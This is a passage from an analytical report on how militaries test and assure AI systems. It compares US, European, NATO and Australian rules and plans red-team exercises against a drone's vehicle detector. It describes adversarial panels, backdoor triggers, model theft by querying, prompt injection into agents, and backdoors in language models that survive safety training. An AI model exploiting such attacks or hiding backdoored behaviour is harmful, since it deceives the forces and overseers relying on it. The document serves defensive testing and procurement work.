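- a duty to fix or reduce exploitable weaknesses if the government rejects the system because of them;
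- source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software, where applicable.

After its acceptance tests, the government's team recommends either accepting the product or returning it to the supplier for repair. Neither JSP 936 nor the British model cards set such a definite consequence for a bad result.

The entry for AI, in a table of places where an attacker might get in, is much less strict. Under it, the team should "consider" poisoning of the training data and model parameters, altered analytics and other attacks, and model extraction. The testers must attack the drone's ground station and radio link if those are in the plan, but they could consider theft of the detector, decide it was unlikely, and not test for it. They need AI specialists only "as appropriate".

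The Pentagon also publishes advice on these tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the testing of AI during development, and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing and runtime assurance among its methods. Slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, list a separate online appendix on cyber testing of AI, planned for August 2025. Such documents may give testers the specific methods that the manuals lack, but suppliers are not obliged to follow them.

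### The demand for speed

On 9 January 2026, nearly seven weeks before the cyber manual took effect, the secretary of war issued an AI strategy with different priorities. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), the secretary tells staff that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and must make this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The memorandum lists test and evaluation as a "blocker" to remove, along with contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute.

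The security argument for fast updates applies here as it does in Britain, and the memorandum describes pushing them out faster than the enemy can adapt. But every new model makes part of the old evidence obsolete. Under the cyber manual, testers have to reassess the risk when new software arrives. Thirty days leaves them little time, because they must first plan the attack, obtain the model and book a test site.

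*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reports that approval to run software on the networks of the US armed services routinely takes three to six months or longer. The Barrier Removal Board can clear individual cases, but Courtney argues that it does not create a standing way for one service to accept a model that another has already approved. Each service decides for itself what evidence is sufficient, including which attacks must be tested. An Air Force evaluation therefore carries no formal weight with the Navy, even for a very similar use. Courtney recommends tiered certification, a standard list of the components in each AI system, and adversarial security testing as part of operational testing.

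The board's power to waive requirements affects the two manuals because the Pentagon wrote them. Their detailed requirements are not in themselves statutory, although some implement duties set by Congress. The board could probably waive the instruction to include evasion in a live fire test, but not a live fire test that the law requires or the duty to produce a framework under section 1513. A supplier should find out whether a waiver applies to its programme, because the final evidence might look complete even if the hardest test never took place.

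The models with the shortest deadline under the strategy also have the least compulsory attack testing. The 30-day target applies to frontier models, the most advanced commercial systems, which are mostly generative. The operational manual excludes generative models, so they are covered only by the general cyber tests, which include an instruction to consider attacks on AI, and by whatever policy the Pentagon adopts under section 1512.

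### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Two US senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, have proposed dealing with frontier suppliers through reporting instead of testing. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 8 October).

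Those companies would tell the Pentagon how they protect their models, who has access to the parameters, and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged them. They would also report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. At least once every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in the model, starting when they found that the problem was material.

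The seven-day limit starts only when the supplier concludes that a weakness is material, so a supplier that investigated slowly would have longer to report, unless the rules also set a limit for deciding. Suppose a supplier's own red team finds on 1 March that a phrase in a captured document makes a planning model leave out enemy units. If the supplier takes until 1 May to conclude that the weakness is material, its report is due on 8 May.

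The $100 million threshold would cover the largest suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, according to Vincent. A small firm that sells a vehicle detector would probably fall below the threshold, even though the theft of its model could matter more to a soldier in the field than the theft of a general office assistant.

The bill was a Senate proposal when Vincent reported on it, and it imposes no duty unless it becomes law. A House Armed Services subcommittee text for the next defence act lists a similar measure, an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme. It also lists a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

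### The supplier as a possible threat

In the threat models so far, the supplier and the ministry are on the same side. In 2026, however, the Pentagon treated one of its own AI suppliers, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, as a security risk.

According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The January strategy had already called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military use, and ordered "any lawful use" wording in contracts for AI services. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In May it announced agreements with eight other technology companies to use their AI on classified networks.

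The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This concern has a technical basis, because any supplier that trains, updates or hosts a model can change how it behaves, and the customer may not be able to tell from the outside. But Anthropic had been open about the two uses it objected to, and it challenged the government's measures in court as unlawful.

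Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic are lawful. In late March 2026 a federal district court found the measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction, according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today). In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about influence. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

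Customers may also ask other suppliers who can change the model after delivery. The drone's supplier could answer with a detector that runs entirely on the aircraft, an update process that needs the ministry's approval, and a record that lets the ministry check which version is installed. A company that serves a language model from its own computers has a harder time reassuring the customer. The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days adds to the difficulty, because each update gives the supplier another opportunity to alter the system. Red-teaming the current version can't resolve this concern, which is about what the supplier might do to the next version.

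### European and NATO documents

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military use, so European defence suppliers take their requirements mainly from national contracts. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, offers them a common vocabulary. A May 2025 annex by its working group on trustworthy AI defines several dozen properties and suggests ways to measure many of them.

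To measure reliability, the European Defence Agency proposes five checks: performance on data like the training data, performance on slightly different data, recognition of very different data, the quality of the system's confidence estimates, and resistance to adversarially altered inputs. These would be a fair outline for testing the drone's detector. The agency's definition of robustness is less useful, because it requires a system to maintain its intended performance "under any circumstances". No detector can do that, and no finite test could demonstrate it. A contract that used the phrase would need to add a threat model and the ODD.

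For data integrity, the annex recommends a hash, a short string that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator's software can recalculate the hash before each flight and compare it with the original. A match is good evidence that nobody has changed the detector since the supplier recorded the hash, but a detector that already had a backdoor at that point would also match. The annex also suggests recording every change and checking the model's behaviour in use, which covers some of what the hash misses.

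The agency offers the least guidance on protecting against theft. It calls the relevant property "AI self-protection" and includes resistance to disclosure and reverse engineering, but lists "None" under metrics. It lists no metric for certification either.

One of the formulas shows why measures designed for accidents can mislead when there is an enemy. The annex defines availability as

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

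where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. A drone system that runs for 190 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore has an availability of 190/200, or 95%. If the failures come at random, a commander can plan around that figure. An enemy who can cause the failure will choose the 10 hours before an assault.

NATO's published commitments are more general. Its members adopted principles of responsible use with the alliance's first AI strategy in 2021, including a commitment to test the security and robustness of AI throughout its life. The European Defence Agency takes its definition of "governability" from these principles. It requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For the drone, a switch that turns off the boxes on the operator's screen would meet part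 of this requirement. It would be of little use against the backdoor that labels marked tanks as lorries, because the operator would see a plausible label and have no reason to use the switch. The principles are political commitments by governments and set no test that a supplier could pass or fail.

### Australia's Information Security Manual

Australia has put AI into its general security rules for computer systems instead of writing a separate directive for military AI. These rules are in the Information Security Manual, a catalogue of numbered controls that organisations select according to their risks. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, by the AI practitioner Ghaith Kayed, traces how the AI controls grew over successive editions of the manual.

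Early controls dealt with prompt injection and required organisations to store models in file formats that cannot run hidden code, which protects against the serialization attacks in section 1512. The December 2025 edition added many more controls, covering model and system cards, the integrity of models and training data, performance monitoring, output filters, and limits on how fast a user can send queries. The March 2026 edition made boards or executive committees accountable for AI and barred training on an organisation's data without the data owners' informed consent.

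The limit on queries partly protects against model theft. An opponent who needs 100,000 answers to train a copy could collect them in under three hours at ten a second, but would need about 69 days at one a minute. The limit works for a model accessed over a network, but not for one on a captured drone.

In June 2026 the manual also began to cover AI as a tool for testers. Its new controls state that organisations use suitable AI models to augment vulnerability assessments, penetration tests and software testing. Kayed points out that the manual does not settle what makes a model suitable. A supplier could buy an AI testing product, run it once and claim to meet the control, so an evaluator would need to see what the product found and how a human team used it.

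The controls are more concrete than most of the European material, and an auditor can check many of them from records. But they are still mainly measures an organisation has in place. None of the controls Kayed describes sets a detection rate for a vehicle detector under attack or requires a trial with physical objects in front of a camera.

### Which documents bind a supplier

Hardly any of these documents binds a supplier by itself. Governments give orders to their officials, who impose duties on suppliers through contracts. The two American manuals therefore matter a great deal to a company whose contract repeats their requirements, and very little to other companies. The advisory documents can also become binding if a contract cites them.

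| Document | Whom it binds in December 2026 | What it adds on attack |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The Pentagon | A policy on AI threats, including model extraction and prompt injection |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon; suppliers once contract rules carry it out | A framework on poisoning, tampering, theft and monitoring |
| CMMC, first phase | Suppliers whose contracts include it | Self-assessed network security, with no test of the model |
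| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Pentagon staff; suppliers through contracts | Compulsory poisoning and evasion in live fire tests; generative AI excluded |
| DoW Manual 5000.103 | Pentagon staff; suppliers through contracts | Compulsory cyber tests; attacks on AI only for consideration |
| Pentagon guidebooks | Nobody | Advice on test methods |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Nobody unless it becomes law | Reports of theft within 72 hours |
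| European Defence Agency annex | Nobody | Definitions and some metrics; none for self-protection |
| NATO principles | Member governments, politically | General commitments to testing and human control |
| Australian manual | Organisations that have to apply it; suppliers through contracts | Controls on data integrity, queries, outputs and monitoring |

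## Planning and running a red-team exercise

A contract can require an attack on an AI system, but few public documents describe how to organise one. The most detailed plan is from DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA set it up because the Pentagon had limited ability to check its deployed AI for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The agency wants to build a red team and try it out on autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. It hopes to leave a process that the rest of the Pentagon can follow.

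Bastian (2025) told prospective bidders in the slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the Pentagon had no testing ground where a team could attack AI by physical, digital and cyber means together, no adequate tools for the job, and no proper guidelines for certifying such a team. A ministry buying one vehicle detector needs something much smaller than SABER, but faces the same decisions in much the same order.

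### Writing the threat model

The team first has to decide which attacker to imitate. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams often do this badly, by concentrating on the model, overlooking easier ways to achieve the same end, or inventing an attacker without consulting intelligence about real ones. Sinha and colleagues recommend a written threat model, as specific as possible, with profiles of particular attackers that the team updates as intelligence comes in. Before the exercise, the team should also estimate how much each part of the system matters to the mission and how likely an enemy is to attack it.

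Using a single attacker profile makes the claims to be tested more specific, but a team that picks the wrong attacker may spend its whole budget on attacks nobody will attempt. Two profiles would probably be enough for the drone: a tank crew that has printed panels but cannot break into any computer, and an intelligence service that can bribe a data labeller, break into the supplier's network and recover a crashed drone.

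To avoid forgetting a method, the team can work through ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, from reconnaissance and first access to theft or damage, and includes case studies. For each entry, the team asks whether its chosen enemy could do this to the drone and would gain anything by it. The shared names also make it easier to compare reports by different teams. But ATLAS can only contain methods that someone has already described, and the team cannot use it to work out what a particular enemy wants. If a threat model lists every technique in ATLAS but names no enemy, its writers have probably copied the catalogue without doing any further analysis.

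The team also has to test the data, sensors and links around the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that earlier work was "overly focused on the model" and neglected these other parts. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, make a similar criticism of work on generative AI. Bastian's slides mark eight points where an enemy could attack. The examples below apply them to the vehicle detector.

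| Point of attack | Example for the drone | What the enemy must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, to poison training data | Misleading objects where survey flights take pictures | The survey area |
| Sensors | Interference with the camera | The drone's line of sight |
| Feed from sensor to database | Images altered on their way to storage | A data link |
| Database | False labels | The labelling firm or the supplier's servers |
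| Model | A backdoor in the base model | The company that trained it |
| Feed to the model in use | Degraded video | The aircraft's electronics |
| Model's answers | Queries that help to copy the detector | A working detector |
| Scene in use | A printed panel or a painted trigger | The roof of a tank |

The last column shows which attacks the tank crew can attempt alone and which depend on breaking into a computer. The resources needed to break in have changed.

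Planners often leave an attack out of a threat model because they assume the enemy lacks the skill or money for it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

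The result therefore makes it a poor assumption that only an intelligence service could get into the labelling firm, though it does not establish that a well-defended supplier would be broken into for $168. A small firm may have nobody watching its network either, and a hostile state may have a capable model without safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience. For the drone, the team should at least add a third profile, an enemy with little money and few specialists who can nevertheless attempt a network break-in, but who would still have to get a panel onto a tank by hand.

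### Turning the threat model into claims

A testable claim of robustness names the attacker, the conditions and the loss that the mission can tolerate. "The detector is robust to attack" names none of these, so no result could clearly refute it. A supplier might instead claim that a tank crew with a full copy of the detector, and up to two square metres of printed panels per vehicle, cannot get a column of five vehicles past the drone unreported on more than one pass in 20. The claim would hold in daylight, between 100 and 400 metres, over farmland without snow. The wording is still too loose if two people could disagree about whether a given result refutes the claim.

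The tolerable loss has to come from the people who will use the drone. Engineers cannot easily work it out from the detector's score, because it depends on how the misses occur. If the detector misses each vehicle with probability m, independently of the others, it misses all five with probability m⁵. Keeping that to one pass in 20 requires

m ≤ 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

Suppose a drone must report a column of five vehicles about 95% of the time, and detecting any one of them is enough. If the drone's chance of missing each vehicle is independent of the others, an attack could cut the detection rate per vehicle from 95% to 45% and the drone would still report the column often enough. But if the attacker's panel design hides either all five vehicles or none, the drone misses the column as often as it misses a single vehicle, and the detection rate per vehicle must stay at 95%. Robustness scores for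 the detector help engineers find faults, but the required score depends on how the misses are related, so the claim should be about how often the drone reports the column.

SABER also measures missions. Its first exercise pits the red team against a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the main measure is the vehicle's average autonomous speed. In the second, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the measure is how often it fails to complete them. Bastian's slides then combine the damage with the effort needed to cause it:

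R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

R is the red team's effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of generating the attack, put on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. R rises when the attack does more damage or becomes faster or cheaper to prepare. DARPA wants R to be 20% above its starting value by the third experiment of each exercise, and hopes for 40% by the fourth.

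Counting the attacker's effort is sensible, since an attack that takes a year to prepare matters less than one that takes an afternoon. But combining effort with the vehicle's performance in a single score, R, can obscure which of them changed. Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is about 2.35. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack with less effort, cutting T to 0.2 and C to 0.1, R rises 31% to about 3.08, although the vehicle still travels at 10 km/h under attack. A buyer should therefore ask for P, T and C separately.

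The drone's measure is also a problem. The slides put its failure rate in the numerator of P, so a better attack would raise P and lower R. The formula works as intended only if the numerator is the drone's success rate under attack.

SABER's central hypothesis is that a team with the new tools and methods can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. This is refutable, but the metric compares the team with its own first attempt. By the ninth month the team will also know the vehicle better, so an increase in R could come partly from practice. A second team with the same amount of time but no new tools would make a fairer comparison, though it would add to the cost.

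### Choosing how much the team knows

DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It used the last term in answer to a question about "no box" access, so "hidden-box" probably means that the red team cannot even query the system.

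The ministry can measure how much protection it gets from keeping the model secret by giving attackers different levels of access to it. If attackers with the full model cut a vehicle's speed from 20 km/h to 10, and attackers who see only the model's outputs cut it to 18, secrecy prevents a further loss of 8 km/h until the enemy captures a vehicle.

Most buyers cannot afford to test at four levels of access. White-box access gives the most information per day of testing because the team does not spend time guessing how the detector works. It also suits a drone that may come down behind enemy lines, where the enemy could examine the detector. Black-box access is the better choice when the supplier relies on secrecy as a defence, or when the detector runs on a guarded server and the enemy can see only its outputs.

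If one team tests at several levels, it should start with the level that gives it the least information, because it cannot forget what it has seen. The report should record how long the team spent at each level and which version of the detector it had. Without those details, an evaluator might take "no successful attack" as evidence of resistance even if the team spent four of its five days getting the software to run.

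### Forming the team

An attack on the drone could involve a printer, a radio transmitter, a stolen password and a good knowledge of machine learning. Few organisations have people who understand all of these. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber teams had exploited an AI component. All the AI teams had, but none reported scanning the system for openings or attacking the conventional software around the model. Sinha and colleagues want to combine the two disciplines, though they acknowledge an opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on it. The case for combining them seems stronger for a drone, because an enemy can use a network break-in to prepare a better printed panel.

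DARPA forms one red team from several contractors and the government. Some companies develop attack techniques, another contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team uses the toolkit at the exercises. All of them share everything they make. A bidder can therefore offer one narrow skill, and DARPA told a questioner that a team with only offensive cyber skills would be competitive.

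Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. A ministry would spend far less on testing one small detector. It could hire a few specialists for a few weeks, but should then expect gaps. If every finding in the team's report is a digital image and the team worked only at its desks, it probably lacked someone who could build and place a physical object.

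The ministry must also decide how independent of the developer the team should be. The supplier's own staff know the system best and can start early, when repairs are cheap, but they have little reason to keep looking once the results are good enough to sell. An outside firm paid by the supplier has a milder conflict of interest, because it may want the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to lead tests itself and move beyond vendor-run evaluations. A reasonable compromise is to let the supplier's team find the easy faults and have the ministry hire another team for the test that counts towards acceptance.

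A red team's independence depends more on practical arrangements than on which firm runs the exercise. The ministry should ask who chose the attacks, who could stop the exercise, and who could change the report before delivery. An attack list that exactly matches the supplier's own security analysis is a warning sign. In SABER, DARPA measures the red team by how effective its attacks are, which gives the team a reason to find weaknesses.

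### Agreeing the rules of engagement

Before testing begins, the red team and the system's owner sign rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, these set out the scope, the threat model, the limits on the attackers and the legal position. The owner decides what it wants from the exercise and protects testers who act in good faith. The team keeps to the agreed limits and puts the owner's priorities ahead of its own curiosity. The team and the owner also agree who will tell outside parties, such as the maker of the base model, about a weakness that affects other customers.

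The scope needs to be defined carefully. In SABER, the team may break into software or use electronic warfare, meaning interference with radio and other signals, if this affects the AI. Conventional attacks with conventional effects are out of scope. The team could tamper with a data feed so that the vehicle misreads the terrain, but cutting the vehicle's communications would not count. This limit makes sense for DARPA, which wants to learn about AI, but a ministry that copied it would need a separate penetration test to check whether an enemy could disable the drone by ordinary means.

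Containment covers what happens if an attack works too well. For the vehicle detector, the rules might say that:

- poisoned images stay in a separate copy of the training data, which the supplier deletes afterwards;
- the team hands back or destroys any copy of the model, along with attacks it prepared on that copy;
- a safety pilot can take control of the drone at any time;
- testers count the printed panels out and back in;
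- one named person on each side can stop the exercise.

Testing attacks on a language-model agent also requires a closed network, so that an injected instruction cannot make the agent send real messages. If testers have to call during a trial to ask whether something is allowed, the rules were incomplete. A test image that later turns up in the supplier's production data is a more serious failure.

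Secrecy restricts red-team exercises. DARPA requires at least a SECRET clearance to take part in SABER's field events and asks to review any publication beforehand. This keeps the methods and the weaknesses they reveal secret, but it excludes specialists without clearances and makes independent checking harder.

The rules also cover what the two sides may say to each other. DARPA told bidders that there would be no back-and-forth with the blue team, the group that supplies and operates the vehicle. The attackers learn from the results of each trial, as an enemy might, and the blue team learns of the weaknesses through feedback. A supplier with an early prototype may gain more from working alongside the attackers, because its engineers can explain an odd result within minutes. This is less suitable for a final test, because the engineers could unintentionally steer the attackers away from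 weaknesses.

### Moving from the desk to the field

Bastian modelled SABER on the Pentagon's existing sequence for cyber tests. Testers study the requirements, map the places where an attacker could get in, and look for weaknesses with the developers' help. They then run an adversarial test during development. Once the system is ready for operational testing, they carry out another cooperative assessment and then a full adversarial one. In 2025, Bastian found that only rudimentary forms of the first three steps existed for AI, and that testers searched for weaknesses in isolation.

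For the drone, the desk study would begin with the eight points of attack. The team would cross out those its chosen enemy cannot reach and check the rest against the supplier's records. This takes days and costs little, but it cannot show that an attack works. It may also miss a real connection that the diagram leaves out, such as a maintenance laptop.

Digital tests come next. The team alters stored images and runs the detector on thousands of them, so it can compare many attacks and repeat each one exactly. But a panel pasted into a photograph does not reflect sunlight, crease or blur as the aircraft turns, so these tests are mainly useful for choosing which attacks to try outdoors.

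A hardware-in-the-loop test feeds simulated or recorded scenes to the drone's real onboard computer, and sometimes to its real camera, on a bench. Suppliers often compress a model to fit a small computer, and the camera may compress the video. Either kind of compression can weaken an attack or create a new weakness. If an attack that worked in the digital tests fails on the bench, the team should find out why before dismissing it, since a small adjustment might make it work again.

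Field trials are slow and expensive, but only they let the team measure how the mission goes under realistic conditions. Each event in DARPA's SABER programme lasts at least seven days. The plan has four experiments for each vehicle, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The first mainly provides a baseline for the team and the vehicle, and DARPA expects little or no new attack capability by then. Between events, contractors develop their techniques in their own facilities. A single field trial would be cheaper, but the team could not use what it learned in another attack, as a real enemy could.

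Field trials also show how attacks affect a system with several sensors. When one bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor was enough, DARPA replied that the team would need to consider effects on several. According to the slides, the ground vehicle can have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A panel that fools the camera may not affect the lidar, so the vehicle might still stop for the obstacle. Testing each sensor alone could therefore exaggerate the danger. It could also miss a fault in the software that combines the sensor data, such as a rule that always uses the camera's reading when it conflicts with another sensor's.

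Bastian chose two vehicles that differ in ways likely to affect an attack. The ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths and carries its own lights. The drone moves freely in three dimensions, relies on ambient light, and may have only an ordinary camera. If a method works on both, DARPA has some reason to expect it will work on other systems. One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this. DARPA has since announced that RACER's technology is ready to pass to users, after a final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

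The team should also test whether an attack can reach its target. Another bidder asked for a guarantee that the blue team would train its model on data the red team had poisoned. DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but gave no such guarantee. It generally expects attackers to gain access as well as cause the effect. This is more realistic than giving the supplier poisoned images. But if the poisoned data never reaches the model, the team learns only that the data checks worked on that occasion, not how the model would have behaved. A buyer who needs both answers can run two trials, one in which the red team has to get the images into the training data and another in which the supplier adds them deliberately.

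The field trial should include operators as well. DARPA will judge its red team partly by how the attacks affect the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle. An operator might notice that a tank has no box around it, and then the attack does less harm than the detector's score suggests. But an operator who has learned to trust the boxes may miss the tank. Operators who know which day the attack is coming will look harder than usual, so the rules should keep the timing from them.

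### Recording, repairing and retesting

The team should record failed attacks as well as successful ones. Otherwise, an evaluator cannot tell whether an attack worked on one attempt in two or one in 200. For each attempt, the log should include the detector's version, the team's access to it, the test conditions, the time and money spent, and the effect on the mission.

Software can do some of this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs attacks on image classifiers and language models through a single interface. The tool stores every exchange, rates its severity and matches it to entries in ATLAS. Its builders, who wrote the paper, say it cuts the time needed "from weeks to hours". Their case study concerns Llama Scout, a general language model from Meta, and they do not report a trial on a military system. Automatic ratings are useful for sorting,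 but they cannot take account of the mission, in which mistaking a tank for a lorry may be worse than missing it. Someone who understands the mission has to check the ratings, looking first for severe weaknesses that the tool has marked as minor.

A small change is often enough to remove a weakness in conventional software, but Sinha and colleagues warn that many weaknesses in AI have no known fix, and that researchers have made little progress on adversarial images in over a decade. They recommend reporting the general weakness separately from each example of it. For the drone, the general weakness is that printed panels can hide vehicles, and one particular pattern is an example. The supplier can retrain the detector to recognise that pattern and close the report on it. The report on the general weakness stays open, and the ministry has to reduce the damage in other ways, such as using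 a thermal camera or taking a second look from another angle.

The detector will nearly always pass a retest that only repeats the old pattern, because the supplier has trained it on that pattern. The team should also get time to design a new attack with knowledge of the repair. If the new attack succeeds as easily as the old one did, the repair works only against the original pattern. The supplier then needs to rerun the ordinary tests, because a detector that has learned to flag patterned roofs might start reporting market stalls as tanks.

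Full exercises are too expensive to repeat after every update. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that manual red-teaming takes skilled staff, planning and time, and presents automated testing as a way to assess systems continuously. A ministry could run the recorded attacks automatically on each new version and bring the human team back for larger changes. It should not rely on the automated set for too long, because a supplier that keeps seeing the same attacks will learn to pass those tests.

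Findings should also reach others who use the same kind of model. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data and told OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same weakness. SABER's plan includes feedback to the blue team, but the programme does not cover improving the vehicle's defences. A ministry that used the plan for a purchase would have to add repairs and retesting, and put both in the contract.

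### The crowdsourced exercise in military medicine

The Pentagon has also used "red-teaming" for a very different exercise, in which its Chief Digital and AI Office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited clinicians and healthcare analysts to look for faults in three well-known language models. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part. They tested the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot, using fictional cases to protect patients. They produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, some related to patients' demographics.

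The participants, who knew what a dangerous medical summary looks like, averaged about four findings each. A small team of hackers would probably have missed many of these. The office planned to turn the results into datasets for judging future products, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises.

The participants were told to simulate real work in military medicine, not to imitate a particular enemy. Under the stricter definition that DARPA cites, this was closer to a large user trial than to a red team. The organisers also hid the models' names, which reduced bias among the testers but prevents an outside buyer from connecting any finding to a product. The total of 800 findings does not show how many were duplicates, how many were serious, or how often each fault would occur in ordinary use.

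| | SABER (plan) | Military medicine exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A ground vehicle and a drone | Three language models |
| Testers | One cleared team of contractors and government staff | Over 200 volunteers from military healthcare |
| Adversary | A capable enemy, with varying access | None in particular |
| Measure | Loss of speed or missions, with time and cost | Number of findings |
| Published result | None found by early December 2026 | Over 800 possible weaknesses and biases |

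A ministry buying a language model for staff work could use both methods. The crowd would find the faults that ordinary users run into, and a smaller team could then try to plant instructions in the documents the model reads. The crowd would help little with the drone, because few soldiers could design a panel that deceives it.

### What has been published so far

No results from a SABER exercise appear to be public as of early December 2026. The timetable may be one reason. DARPA expected to start in early November 2025 and spend four months on preparation and nine on the ground vehicle, so that exercise would only now be ending even if it had kept to schedule. Kitware's announcement in May suggests that some of the work began later. Classification is another reason, and detailed results may never be released.

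Companies have said more about their intentions than their results. Kitware says its approach "uncovers weaknesses that might otherwise remain hidden until deployment", but it wrote this when announcing the contract and gave no example. *Trusted AI for the Integrated Force*, a 2026 paper by the defence company Thales, sets out its recommendations for Britain. The paper lists red-teaming, safety cases and acceptance criteria among what military AI needs, but reports no exercise by Thales itself. Advai's account of the AI Model Arena describes a method of comparison but gives no results under attack.

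Companies have good reasons not to publish red-team results, since a detailed report could help an enemy and embarrass a customer. The lack of a published report is therefore weak evidence about how well a product resists attack. A ministry can ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement, including the rules of engagement and the log of failed attempts. A supplier that has carried out a serious exercise should be able to provide these documents.

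## Showing that training data and bought-in models have not been poisoned

A red team can put a printed panel on a tank, fly the drone over it and count how often the detector misses the tank. It cannot test for a backdoor planted during training in the same way, because it does not know what the trigger looks like. To show that poisoning is unlikely, the supplier therefore has to rely more on records of how it built the detector than on tests of the finished model.

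### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

A backdoored model usually does its normal job well, because an attacker needs the buyer to accept it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models during fine-tuning. These models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data, and mostly behaved normally even when a prompt contained something similar to the trigger.

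There are too many possible triggers for testers to find the right one by guessing. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. A mark painted on a vehicle could have any shape, colour and position, so testers could not even list the possibilities.

If the bribed worker in the earlier example also labelled the test images, they would label any tank with the painted mark as a lorry, and the test would score the detector as correct when the backdoor made it do the same. The supplier should have a different firm label the test set.

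Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which backdoors in language models survived the usual safety training. Training the models against attacks sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to detect.

### Where the data came from and who could change it

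The most detailed official advice on this evidence is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, among others, to review the advice.

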